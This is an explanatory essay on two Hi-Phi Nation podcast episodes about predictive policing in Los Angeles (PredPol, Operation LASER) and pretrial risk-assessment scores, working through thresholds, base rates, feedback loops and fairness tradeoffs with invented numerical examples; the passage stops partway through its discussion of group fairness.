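# Barry Lam's Hi-Phi Nation episodes on predictive algorithms and criminal justice

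## What are the two episodes, and what do they ask?

*The Precrime Unit* and *Risky Business* are two episodes of *Hi-Phi Nation*, a podcast that the philosopher Barry Lam writes, produces and hosts. They came out on 31 January and 16 February 2019 and opened the show's third season. Both are about statistical algorithms that use records of past crimes or offenders to make forecasts that police officers and judges act on. The first episode covers predictive policing, in which police departments use forecasts of where crime will occur or who will be involved to direct their officers. The second covers risk assessment, which gives a judge or other official a score estimating the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

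### Lam and his show

Lam took his doctorate at Princeton and spent 16 years at Vassar College, where he was an associate professor in 2019. He moved to the University of California, Riverside in the fall of 2023, according to Mathes (2025), *Antidote to criminal system?*, a profile that appeared with his first book, *Fewer Rules, Better People*. Duke Today's *What Philosophy Sounds Like* (2017) lists his teaching areas at Vassar as epistemology (the theory of knowledge), philosophy of science and philosophy of language. He was not a specialist in criminal law, and his background in epistemology may explain why the episodes keep returning to the question of what a fact about a group entitles anyone to believe about one member of it.

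The podcast began in January 2017 as a ten-episode series. Late in 2018, Hi-Phi Nation (2018) announced that the online magazine Slate would distribute the third season. Lam remained the sole producer and host. Hi-Phi Nation told its followers that he made the show from an attic at Vassar with "total freedom but also little budget."

Most philosophy podcasts are discussions between a host and a guest, while Hi-Phi Nation builds its episodes around stories. Lam gave Chronogram, a Hudson Valley magazine, the example of free will. He made an episode about how American courts treat addicts who relapse, and whether they punish a choice or a symptom, instead of staging a discussion of the arguments. *About Hi Phi Nation* describes the show as one that "begins with a story" and draws ideas and unexamined assumptions out of it. The finished episodes fit that description, but Lam makes them in roughly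 the reverse order. In *Philosopher and Podcaster Barry Lam interviewed by Alex King*, he said that a typical episode starts with a paper he has read or a philosopher he has talked to. He then looks for a case, and for somebody involved in it who will talk. He cuts the interviews down to their best pieces and writes his own narration around them.

Lam makes much of the argument in his narration, but he often uses it to present views that are not his own, which matters to anyone citing the episodes. In *The Precrime Unit*, for instance, the designer of one Los Angeles program declined an interview, so Lam charitably reconstructs the designer's reasoning and then gives the other side.

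In an interview with Engaged Philosophy (2019), Lam called the pair "two of my favorites" and said he hoped that listeners might one day write amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders submit to a court) on risk assessment. He also said that an officer in charge of new technology for a large metropolitan area had appreciated the episodes' fairness and had made a decision that Lam thought the show informed. Lam named neither the officer nor the decision, so his account is hard to assess. The effect on teaching is clearer, since Hi-Phi Nation marks both episodes as prominently used in courses by the beginning of 2020.

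### The questions and the guests

For the first episode, *The Precrime Unit* (2019), Lam spent a week in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles, with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department. The episode describes a "lopsided campaign" by a few activists against billions of dollars of public and Silicon Valley money, then turns to whether it is just to use statistical predictions for profiling and police intervention. Hamid Khan and Jamie Garcia speak for the coalition, and the episode includes recordings of the city's police commissioners at their public meetings. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist then at the University of Texas at Austin who had spent years observing the department from inside, explains the technology. Flora Salim, a machine-learning researcher, describes an experiment in forecasting crime from the movements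 of phone users. Renee Bolinger is the philosopher among the guests.

Bolinger is the only guest to appear in both episodes. The second also features Megan Stevenson, then at George Mason University; John Raphling of Human Rights Watch; Georgi Gardiner, a philosopher then at Oxford; and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who led the Humanizing Machine Intelligence project there. UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7* introduces Stevenson as an economist who does empirical research on bail and algorithmic risk assessment. Three of the five guests are philosophers, a different mix from the first episode. Hi-Phi Nation advertised the second episode as "a deep dive into the justice of the practice" in its notice *Episode 2 is out today* (2019).

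The second episode, Hi-Phi Nation's *Risky Business* (2019), asks how many innocent people the state may jail to keep one dangerous person from going free. It adds that the Supreme Court has refused to answer this question, and that many courts now take their answer from an algorithm. The episode focuses on bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. Reformers had widely welcomed risk scores as a replacement for these hearings. The episode's page suggests that the scores may be putting more people in jail, and that the common complaints about racial bias and bad data miss problems that are "much deeper, and even harder to solve."

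Lam says at the start of the first episode that he will follow algorithms "from the streets to the prisons," but the two episodes deal mostly with policing and pretrial detention, the jailing of people whom no court has yet convicted. They spend much less time on sentencing, although the show's summary for teachers mentions it too. The Appeal's *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, a podcast episode on the same subject, notes that the tools were already being used in sentencing and parole decisions. The difference matters because a risk score at sentencing only adjusts the penalty for someone the state may already punish, while a defendant at a bail hearing is still presumed innocent.

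The show's pages link to a full transcript of each episode, and those are the texts to quote from. The machine-made captions of *The Precrime Unit* are unreliable. They get names wrong ("Barry Lamb" for the host, "Vasser" for his college, "Sarah Brain" for Brayne), omit most of what is said between about the twentieth and thirtieth minutes, and a few minutes later repeat a single remark many times.

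### Why the problem is not the one in "Minority Report"

The first episode takes its title from *Minority Report*, Steven Spielberg's 2002 film based on a story by Philip K. Dick. In the film, psychics foresee violent crimes, Tom Cruise pieces their visions together on a large screen, and a squad called the Precrime Unit arrests the culprits before they act. Lam credits the film with one accurate prediction, the control room, which he compares to the data centers that the Los Angeles police were then building. He finds the rest unrealistic. The film's crimes are what he calls "bourgeois fantasies", such as the murder of a cheating spouse, with affluent white people as both victims and perpetrators. The real programs target property crime, drug dealing and gang shootings, so they mostly affect poor neighborhoods and people of color.

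By then *Minority Report* had become a standard comparison, and the industry had its own reason to reject the comparison. A photograph in Wang (2017), *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*, shows Jeffrey Brantingham, co-developer of the policing software PredPol, with the caption "This is not Minority Report." Lam agrees that predictive policing differs from what the film shows, but he doesn't find the difference reassuring.

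His main complaint, a philosophical one, is that the film treats free will as the problem with predicting crime, because people can choose otherwise and the psychics might be wrong. "In the real world, free will isn't the issue," Lam says in *The Precrime Unit*, and the real problems are "more basic, maybe even harder." He says little at that point to defend the claim, but it is easy to defend. A psychic predicts what one man will do on one day, so if he can still change his mind, the prediction may be false and the arrest a mistake. A statistical forecast puts a person in a group of whom, say, a quarter have gone on to offend. That figure can be right even if everyone in the group chooses freely, because it already allows for the three quarters who won't offend, and this defendant may be one of them.

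Free will still has some place in the subject. The reading list for *Philosophy of Crime and Punishment*, a sample Hi-Phi Nation course built around the podcast, pairs these two episodes with an exchange between the philosophers Christopher New and Saul Smilansky over whether it could ever be right to punish someone before the crime. New saw no objection in principle if the future offense is certain enough. Smilansky replied that respecting people means leaving them the chance to refrain. Their debate starts from the near-certainty that the psychics have, but judges and police have nothing close to it. They must ask what they may do to someone based on a probability, often a low one.

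### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

An invented example shows what is at stake and fixes the vocabulary. Suppose that 1,000 defendants are awaiting trial in some county, and that 100 of them would commit a violent crime if released. In life nobody could know this. The example just stipulates it. The share of a group that in fact offends is its base rate, here 10 percent. (Outside of examples the base rate usually has to be the share *recorded* as offending, which may be a different number.)

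The court buys a tool that gives each defendant a risk score based on facts such as age and past arrests. This is person-based prediction, which scores or ranks named individuals by their estimated chance of offending. Somebody must also set a threshold, the score above which the tool recommends detention to the judge. Suppose 200 defendants score above the threshold, and 50 of them would commit a violent crime.

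By ordinary standards, the tool has some predictive value. One in four of the people it flags is dangerous, compared with one in ten of all defendants and one in sixteen of those below the threshold. If the judge follows its advice every time, the county jails 200 people and prevents 50 of them from committing violent crimes. The other 150 are false positives, people flagged as dangerous who would have hurt nobody. Another 50 dangerous defendants score below the threshold and go home.

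Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. If the county raised it to detain only the 60 defendants with the highest scores, perhaps 24 of them would be dangerous. The number of harmless people in jail would drop from 150 to 36, but the number of dangerous people released would rise from 50 to 76. If the county lowered it to detain 400 defendants, perhaps 75 of them would be dangerous, which would leave 25 dangerous people free and 325 harmless people in jail. Going from 60 detentions to 200 adds about four harmless people for every extra dangerous one, and going from 200 to 400 adds seven, because the county has already detained the people with the highest scores and the rest are closer to average.

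A more accurate tool would reduce both kinds of mistake at once, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. The data can't determine how many mistakes of one kind are acceptable to prevent one of the other, which is the question of *Risky Business* in numerical form. At the first threshold, the county jails three harmless people for each dangerous one it stops, and whoever set the threshold has in effect judged that ratio acceptable. The show's page attributes the answer to the algorithms, which is slightly imprecise, because the software ranks people and some official or vendor sets the threshold.

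The base rate matters as much as the quality of the tool. If only 20 in 1,000 defendants in another county would commit a violent crime, a tool as good as the first, which catches half of the dangerous defendants and wrongly flags one in six of the rest, would flag 10 dangerous people and about 163 harmless ones. That is about sixteen harmless people for each dangerous one, up from three in the first county, even though the tool is just as able to tell them apart. Any attempt to predict serious violence faces this difficulty, because such violence is rare even among people under arrest.

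The word "innocent" in the episode's question most naturally fits the 150, who would never have committed the crime the county feared. But the 50 have not committed it either on the day the judge locks them up, and no court has convicted any of the 200 of the charge that brought them in. Nobody can tell the 150 from the 50 afterward, because jailing a harmless defendant leaves no evidence that he was harmless. Releasing a dangerous one may end up in the newspaper, so an official who worries about blame will notice that mistake far more than jailing someone harmless.

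Suppose, finally, that the county scores 1,000 street blocks instead of 1,000 people, using only the times, places and types of past crimes, and sends its patrols to the 200 blocks with the highest scores. This is place-based prediction, which makes forecasts about locations without using data on named individuals. The same arithmetic of thresholds and base rates applies, but a mistake seems to do much less harm, because a patrol car spends an hour on a quiet street and nobody goes to jail. The activists in the first episode dispute whether the harm is so small for the people who live on that street and see the car there every day.

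## What does "The Precrime Unit" show about policing in Los Angeles?

"The Precrime Unit" opens in mid-December 2018 at the year's last meeting of the Los Angeles Police Commission, five civilian volunteers whom the mayor appoints to oversee the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). The first agenda item was a charity's gift of $35,000 to turn a conference room in the department's West Bureau into a Community Safety Operations Center, where staff pool and analyze police data. Eleven people, each allotted two minutes, spoke against the gift. The four commissioners present accepted it 4–0, and two protesters were told to leave the room.

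The department had opened its first such center in South Los Angeles after violence rose there in 2016. Lam reports that homicides and gun violence then fell significantly, and that Mayor Eric Garcetti promised a center for every bureau. Supporters also hoped that impartial data would replace the prejudices of a once notorious department.

One speaker told the commissioners that the centers combine license plate readers, body cameras and other surveillance to single people out, and that they "prime officers" to expect danger and so to use force. Commissioner Shane Goldsmith acknowledged the concerns but told the protesters that nothing short of abolishing the police would satisfy them. This was roughly accurate, since Jamie Garcia, an organizer with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, said in Truthdig's *The Disastrous 'War on Terror' Has Come Home* that the group wants the prediction programs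 dismantled as a step toward the long-term goal of abolition. Garcia objects that the programs locate the risk in a person or a place and leave out poverty, racism and a lack of schools. A more accurate forecast wouldn't address that objection, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

### PredPol

PredPol, the policing software that Jeffrey Brantingham helped develop, makes place-based predictions. The sociologist Sarah Brayne explains in the episode that the software uses the time, place and type of past crimes, gives more weight to recent ones, and marks 500-by-500-foot boxes where crime is most likely. Officers get the boxes at the start of a shift and drive to them when they have no calls to answer. They may catch someone in the act, but the main hope is that a parked police car will deter thieves.

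The fullest public account of PredPol's use in Los Angeles is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), an audit the commission ordered in August 2018. The LAPD first used the software in its Foothill area in 2011. By the time of the audit, it was using PredPol only for car theft and for burglary or theft from vehicles. The program analyzed ten years of records to forecast crime over the next 12 hours.

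Lam says the underlying model is the one geologists use for earthquake aftershocks. In such a model, each box has a background rate of crime, and every new crime there temporarily raises the rate. The rate at time *t* is μ + Σ *k*e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)), where μ is the background rate, *k* is the boost from a crime at time *tᵢ*, and ω sets how fast the boost fades.

Suppose a box averages one car break-in every 50 days, or 0.02 a day, and each break-in raises that rate by 0.03, an increase that halves every week. Two break-ins yesterday would raise the rate to 0.08. It would fall to 0.05 after a week and 0.035 after two. The software would rank this box far above its neighbors, but even at the peak, the chance of a break-in on a given day would be less than one in ten.

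Lam says it's not clear why the earthquake model works for crime, and that the reason doesn't matter if the forecast is accurate. Criminologists have a partial explanation, which is that a thief who succeeds on one street tends to come back to it. They call this near-repeat victimization.

The inspector general summarized two published studies of a field experiment in three Los Angeles police areas and two districts of Kent, in England. Crime was almost twice as likely in the boxes chosen by the algorithm as in those chosen by human analysts. Patrols that followed the algorithm cut expected crime by 7.4 percent, about twice the reduction from patrols that followed the analysts. The second study found no significant change in the proportion of minorities among the people arrested. Brantingham co-wrote both studies, so neither was an independent test. The second study also compared arrests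 under the software only with arrests under the LAPD's existing practice, so if the software reproduced a skew in that practice, the study would still find no significant change.

The coalition complains that PredPol keeps sending police to the same neighborhoods until people there feel occupied. The audit's location data for January 2019 give that complaint limited support. Police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes, and about 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute, which suggests officers were mostly driving through. Two-thirds of the boxes had ten visits or fewer all month, but about one in seven had roughly a visit a day or more, and eight boxes had over 200 visits. The busiest boxes were mainly commercial areas or contained police buildings, so most of this traffic was probably not on residential streets. The data don't show what officers did on the longer visits.

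### Forecasting crime from phone check-ins

Lam calls PredPol "version 1.0" because it uses only crime data to predict crime. His example of what could come next is the work of the machine-learning researcher Flora Salim, who used data from Foursquare, an app on which people "check in" at restaurants, shops and other places. In *Crime event prediction with dynamic features*, Rumi, Deng and Salim (2018) divided Brisbane and New York City into small census regions and the day into three-hour intervals. They then predicted whether at least one crime of a given type would occur in each region in the next interval. The six types included theft, assault and drug offenses.

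The New York data contained 227,428 check-ins by 1,083 users, and the Brisbane data only 20,454 by 611. The researchers used these to compute six measures, including how crowded a region was, how many of its visitors were new, and how similar the visitors' habits were. Most regions of Brisbane had no check-ins at a given hour, so the team estimated the missing values with the kind of algorithm used to recommend films, on the assumption that regions that are similar at some hours are probably similar at others. They trained several standard models on about 70 percent of the period, with and without the check-in measures, and tested them on the rest.

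Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen region with a crime a higher score than a randomly chosen region without one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Their most consistent model, a random forest, improved most on morning assaults in Brisbane, where its AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.73. In New York, most gains were only 0.01 or 0.02.

RMIT University, where the team worked, announced that the system was "16 per cent more accurate" at predicting assaults in Brisbane. The figure matches that gain of 0.08 if the gain is taken as a share of the 0.5 between a coin toss and perfection. The paper's significance test gives the improvement a p-value of 0.172, well above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so it may be due to chance. Most of the small gains in New York were statistically significant, probably because the city had far more data.

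The paper also lists accuracy rates above 95 percent for many of the Brisbane forecasts. These rates mean little because crime in any one small region over three hours is so rare that a program predicting "no crime" everywhere would do about as well.

Lam says on air that Salim's team "were able to get accuracy without needing crime histories" and that movement patterns alone were enough. The published experiment doesn't support this, because Rumi and colleagues added the check-ins to models that already used crime history, local businesses and demographics. They found that crime history had the strongest connection with future crime. Lam also reports general patterns, such as more crime as a place becomes less popular. For theft in Brisbane, the researchers found this pattern in the late afternoon but the opposite after nine at night.

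The study does show that data people produce for other purposes can improve a crime forecast a little. Salim's group has since moved closer to police operations. Rumi, Shao and Salim (2020), in *Realtime Predictive Patrolling and Routing with Mobility and Emergency Calls Data*, combined check-ins with emergency calls to plan patrol routes. Lam worries about who gets to refuse surveillance. He says that affluent people usually win fights over how much the police may watch them, and that they may trade away the privacy of the poor for their own safety.

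### Operation LASER

The LAPD's most disputed program, Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), also made predictions about individual people. It began in the Newton area in September 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by the time of the audit. The department designed it with a research firm, Justice & Security Strategies, and compared it to laser surgery, with officers removing violent offenders from a neighborhood as a surgeon removes tumors. One part of the program mapped gun crime and sent patrols to "LASER zones," while another, the Chronic Offender Program, kept a list of people identified as chronic offenders.

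Analysts read arrest reports and field interview cards, the notes that officers make after stopping or talking to someone. They picked out names connected with violence or guns and gave each person points. The inspector general published the scheme:

| Ground for points | At the start | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
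| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contacts" in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The 12 people with the most points in each area went on its list. Officers then received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts. They could follow up by sending a warning letter, knocking on the person's door, or checking whether the person was obeying the terms of parole.

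The threshold was therefore a person's rank within an area, not a level of danger. Police had to find 12 names in a quiet area just as they did in a violent one, so a person could make the list in one area with a record that would not have put them on it in another.

Lam's charitable case for LASER starts from the claim that a very small number of people commit a disproportionate share of a neighborhood's crime. If police can identify and remove those people, everyone else becomes safer, with less "collateral damage" than from a sweep of the whole neighborhood. On this view, the scoring is also race-neutral because it uses only facts that correlate with future crime. A defender would say that if it selects only young Black and Latino men, that is because they are the ones who meet the neutral conditions.

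The argument is reasonable if the points measure a person's own conduct, but Lam's first objection is that some of them measure police activity. He says an officer who wants to give someone points can just start a conversation and call it a quality interaction. LAPD staff told the inspector general that a contact counted only if the interview card described an incident involving a gun, which would make this abuse harder. But none of the documents the department handed over contained that definition.

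The objection is stronger than Lam makes it, because the first four grounds in the original scheme could give a person at most 20 points, and any points above that had to come from police contacts. *LAPD's predictive algorithm is inaccurate, dehumanizes offenders* (Lewis-Simó, 2018), a student newspaper column that drew on the department's court-released documents, reports that each of the top ten people on the 2012 bulletin had more than 25 points. Each of them therefore got at least six points from contacts, and only contacts could determine the order among people who already had the full 20. One person gained nine points in two months, after officers stopped them twice a day on four occasions.

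Gang membership is also open to interpretation. Lam points out that in a neighborhood with gangs, an officer could connect almost anyone to a gang member, and he asks whether the points would go to "the skinny Asian neighbor or the Latino neighbor." The written rule was narrower than he suggests, since it gave points for being a gang member, not for knowing one. But the LAPD's instructions didn't say how to decide who was a member, so analysts still had to make the kind of judgment that worries Lam.

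The last objection concerns race. Chief Michel Moore stressed that the algorithms don't use race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). A coalition speaker in the episode replies that Black people in Los Angeles were five times as likely as white people to be stopped in 2017, and that stops produce interview cards. Suppose two men behave alike, but officers stop one of them five times as often. He may collect five contact points to the other's one, even though nobody has entered his race. An input that carries information about race in this way is a proxy for it, and the proxy remains when race is left out of the formula.

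The audit found that 53 percent of the 233 people on the active lists were Latino, 31 percent Black and 15 percent white, compared with 49, 34 and 12 percent of the people the LAPD had arrested for serious violent crimes since 2012. So the lists were not noticeably more skewed than violent-crime arrests. Critics can answer that arrests are police data too, and MyNewsLA reported their argument that parole and gang records let the department profile by proxy. That first objection is weaker for robbery or homicide, which somebody usually reports, than it would be for drug possession. Still, the comparison shows only that LASER matched the existing pattern of arrests, not that the pattern was fair.

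### How a forecast can confirm itself

Biased records do more damage when police act on them and then record the results. For example, a city might have equal amounts of drug dealing in two districts, North and South. Police mostly discover this crime by being present, and each of the city's ten patrols finds five offenses a week in either district. If, for historical reasons, six patrols work in North and four in South, the records will show 30 offenses a week in North and 20 in South.

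If the city now assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime, North gets six again and the records come out the same every week, so new data neither increases nor corrects the original imbalance. If the city instead sends every patrol to the district with the higher count, the next week's records show 50 offenses in North and none in South. The forecast then looks perfect even though the two districts are still identical.

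How far this happened in Los Angeles depends on the program. PredPol marked only the highest-ranked boxes, which resembles the second rule. But the LAPD used it for car theft and break-ins, which owners generally report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Visible patrols may also prevent some crimes, which would lower the count. The loop was therefore probably weak with PredPol, though Lam rightly adds that police have conflicting incentives about what they record.

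LASER was more exposed to this feedback loop. The bulletins were meant to list people for officers to "proactively seek out." When officers found someone on the list, they could fill out another interview card, which would add points and make that person more likely to stay on it. Lewis-Simó called the process cyclical. The gun requirement that LAPD staff described would have slowed it, if analysts applied that requirement.

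### What an officer sees

Brayne's fieldwork with the LAPD combined ride-alongs, observations and interviews. Lam asks her whether she saw anything like predictive arrest, in which police act without the usual legal grounds. She says she did not. She mostly saw "consensual stops," in which an officer walks up to someone and starts talking. Anyone may legally decline, but she notes that a known gang affiliate on parole or probation can't walk away as easily. During the conversation, the officer may notice something that supplies individualized suspicion, the grounds specific to that person that the law requires before police may detain or search them. Police still needed those grounds in the stops she describes, but the score could affect whom officers approached.

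Brayne then asks whether being inside a predictive box, or having a high score, makes a person's actions look more suspicious. A man looking into parked cars might be trying to find his own or choosing one to rob. An officer who has just read a forecast of car thefts on that block has a reason to favor the second interpretation. Brayne presents this as an open question and doesn't measure how often it happens. Whether a statistic could justify the suspicion is a separate question.

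The LAPD's documents gave officers mixed guidance on stops. The approved bulletin warned that the listed person was not wanted and that officers could not treat the bulletin as grounds for a stop "without additional specific facts." That wording still allowed a score to be the deciding factor once an officer had some small fact to add. The department's instructions were looser, stating that officers "may stop" and interview listed people and that "in many situations" stops should be constitutional and legal. The inspector general recommended saying that stops should be constitutional and legal in all situations.

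### The end of the programs

The department had suspended its chronic offender lists in August 2018, five months before the episode aired, but the public learned of this only from the audit in March 2019. The database, which was supposed to identify the city's most dangerous offenders, then held 637 people, 112 of them with no points. Several areas had ignored the scheme and taken names from officers' informal referrals. Where the records gave details, 44 percent of the people had one violent-crime arrest or none, and about half had no gun arrest.

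The audit also undercuts some of the coalition's claims. Most listed people had little or no recorded contact with police as a result of the program, and officers who went looking for someone usually didn't find them. Garcia had told Truthdig that LASER singled out homes for eviction. Department materials did list eviction as a possible tactic, but the auditors found that nearly all the locations officers had picked were businesses or public places, and evictions generally did not appear in the database. The poor quality of the records weakens this evidence.

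Nobody could establish whether LASER reduced violence. Justice & Security Strategies credited it with a 56 percent fall in homicides in Newton, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but the firm was evaluating a program it had helped design. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell 5 percent inside LASER zones and 4 percent outside them in the same police areas. The recorded hours of police presence were also unreliable, because up to a third of them came from cars parked at police buildings inside a zone.

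Moore and other leaders ended the rest of LASER on 10 April 2019, a day after commissioners questioned its effectiveness. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times the data were "inconsistent." Goldsmith, who had voted for the operations center four months earlier, praised the decision and said the programs had eroded public trust.

PredPol lasted another year. BuzzFeed News reported a memo of 15 April 2020 in which Moore ended its use immediately because of the pandemic's effect on the city's budget, not because of the activists' concerns. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars." A year earlier, the inspector general had noted that the LAPD was getting the software free, so the department may have been facing a new bill for a product whose value it couldn't demonstrate. The audit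 had found two tracking systems that disagreed widely. In the Harbor area, one recorded 9 hours of PredPol patrols in 2018 and the other 373. MuckRock covered the problem in *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*.

Police use of prediction has continued since these two programs. In 2026, the news site 404 Media described, in *DHS' Secretive 'Predictive Policing' Unit Pulling People Over*, secretive units inside the Department of Homeland Security that analyze Americans' financial data and have local police pull people over. The description is brief and gives no figures for how many people the police stopped or how often the predictions were right. If it is accurate, one agency makes the prediction and another makes the stop, so a driver would have trouble finding out that a prediction was involved. Garcia had warned of something similar in the Truthdig interview, arguing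 that local predictive policing was part of a national data-sharing system that developed after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

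## Can a risk score justify jailing or suspecting one person?

A mistaken forecast on the street usually leads to an unwanted conversation or a search, but at a bail hearing it can put someone in jail for weeks. *Risky Business* addresses how many harmless people the state may jail to stop one dangerous person. The question stems from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed judges to jail defendants before trial to prevent future crimes if the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty. The Court didn't specify how dangerous a person must be, and Megan Stevenson told UVA Law that "there hasn't been any real careful thought" about that.

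### How a score reaches a judge

The designers of a bail tool look through old cases for facts that went together with missed court dates or new arrests, and they turn those facts into points. They then sort the totals into categories from low to high risk, according to *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

One of the best-known tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Its scale for predicting new arrests runs to 13 points. A defendant gets 3 points for having another charge pending, 2 for being under 23 and 2 for having served a jail or prison sentence. Past violent convictions and recent missed court dates can each add up to 2 points. Having a past misdemeanor conviction adds 1 point, and so does having a past felony conviction. A 21-year-old with no convictions who was already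 awaiting trial on another charge gets 5 points, which the PSA converts to a 4, in the upper half of its scale from 1 to 6.

Local officials adopt a chart that translates a score, such as the 4, into a recommendation for the judge. Typically, the chart recommends release for low scores, cash bail or electronic monitoring for moderate ones, and detention for high ones. Stevenson considers where to draw those lines "the most important question." A county can redraw them without changing the formula. In a letter to California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that Santa Cruz County redrew these lines and doubled the number of people it assigned to supervised release.

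Setting any such threshold means accepting some ratio of harmless people jailed to dangerous people stopped, which was three to one in the invented county with 1,000 defendants. A judge who goes by instinct also accepts some ratio, but nobody can work out what it is. The tools have an advantage here, because people can argue about a threshold only if they know what it is.

### What happened in Kentucky

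Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines the effects of risk scores in practice. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions and told judges to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason not to. Stevenson compared outcomes before and after the law, using records of more than a million criminal cases.

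The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, with the largest increase among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

The share of defendants who got out of jail before trial rose much less, presumably because many of those who no longer had to post bail would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and rearrests didn't fall, and if anything rose slightly. That is disappointing if better information was supposed to let courts release more people without reducing safety.

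Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in detention once she accounted for regional differences. Judges in mostly white rural counties had become more lenient than judges elsewhere, so white defendants across the state benefited more at first.

A before-and-after comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the scores, especially since the same law also changed Kentucky's drug penalties. Still, reformers had expected many more releases and critics had expected the tool itself to widen racial gaps, and the results don't fit either prediction well. They also give only weak support to the suggestion on the episode's page that the scores may be putting more people in jail. Lucas County, Ohio, is stronger evidence for it, since Human Rights Watch found that detention rose there after the county adopted the PSA. But in New Jersey, which used the tool as one part of a much larger reform, the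 number of people in jail before trial fell significantly, so the rules around a score seem to matter at least as much as the score.

### Raphling's objections

John Raphling, the Human Rights Watch researcher who appears in *Risky Business*, wants courts to stop using risk scores rather than adopt better rules for them. In a statement from Human Rights Watch (2018), he said that risk assessment is "simply replacing one unfair system of incarceration with another." His organization also criticized the old system. It found that between 2011 and 2015, California jailed or demanded bail from nearly half a million people who were arrested for felonies but never found guilty.

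The 2020 letter makes the argument most fully. It objects that the tools take facts out of context. The PSA treats a person who missed court because of illness and came in the next day the same as one who fled the state. The letter also says that the PSA gives any earlier felony the same weight, whether it was a minor theft or a murder. The objection about felonies is only partly fair, since the PSA adds points for violent convictions, but the one about missed court dates is valid.

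Human Rights Watch also argues that the tools predict arrests rather than crimes, which counts against people from heavily policed neighborhoods. Arrest history, employment and housing can act as proxies for race and class, as can the police stops used to assign LASER's points.

The organization wants to replace scores with strict limits on who is eligible for detention at all, followed by individual hearings with real standards of proof. The limits are the stronger half of the proposal because they don't require prediction. If the law makes shoplifters ineligible for detention, nobody has to guess which shoplifters are dangerous. The hearings still require prediction, and a judge deciding whether a defendant is dangerous will look at the same arrest record and draw on her own generalizations.

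### How bad is a month in jail?

Stevenson has since tried to answer the episode's question with numbers. She wrote the 2022 article *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* with Sandra Mayson, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The article takes the Salerno test literally, as requiring that detention prevent more harm than it inflicts. To compare the two harms, Stevenson and Mayson ran an online survey that asked people to imagine suffering both.

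Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between the two, for example between spending a month in jail and being burgled. The next question lengthened or shortened the jail stay depending on their answer, and at the end they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. Stevenson told UVA Law that the researchers avoided asking about third parties because people tend to assume that anyone facing jail "did something bad."

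The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. According to The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, nearly a third of respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's.

These answers set a very high bar for detention. If 30 days in jail are as bad as one assault, then jailing someone for *d* days prevents at least as much harm as it causes only if the chance of preventing an assault is at least *d*/30. That chance must be about 50 percent for two weeks in jail and 100 percent for a month. But in the highest-risk group of one widely used tool, only 2.5 percent of people were rearrested for a violent offense within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offense,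 causing about 40 times the harm it prevented. Even in the invented county, where one in four people above the threshold was dangerous, month-long detentions would cause four times as much harm as they prevented.

One objection is that the survey left out murder and rape, and a small chance of a murder might outweigh a good deal of jail time. Another is that rearrests undercount crimes, although the ratio would still be 20 to 1 if police caught only half of the offenders. On the other hand, jail may cause some of the crime it is supposed to prevent. *Evidence that a single day in jail causes immediate and long-lasting harms* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024) reviews research in which detention worsened both later offending and court attendance from the first day.

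The hardest objection is that a defendant whom the police have arrested for good reason has a weaker claim to consideration than a future victim. Many people feel this way, and Stevenson and Mayson admit the force of the objection, but they point out that a court can't discount a defendant's suffering because he is probably guilty and also presume him innocent. They take the cost-benefit test from existing law, without endorsing it, and find that existing practice fails it badly.

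### Why a tool cannot be fair in every sense

So far the arithmetic has treated all defendants alike. Suppose the 1,000 defendants in the invented county belong to two groups of 500, and that more people in group A would offend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released | 80 | 20 |
| Would not offend | 420 | 480 |
| Flagged as dangerous | 160 | 40 |
| Flagged, and would offend | 40 | 10 |
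| Flagged, but would not offend | 120 | 30 |

In both groups, 25 percent of the people the tool flags are dangerous, so a judge has no reason to take a flag more seriously in one group than in the other. The tool also flags half of the dangerous people in each group. But it flags 29 percent of the harmless people in group A and only 6 percent of those in group B, so a harmless defendant in group A is more than four times as likely to be jailed by mistake.

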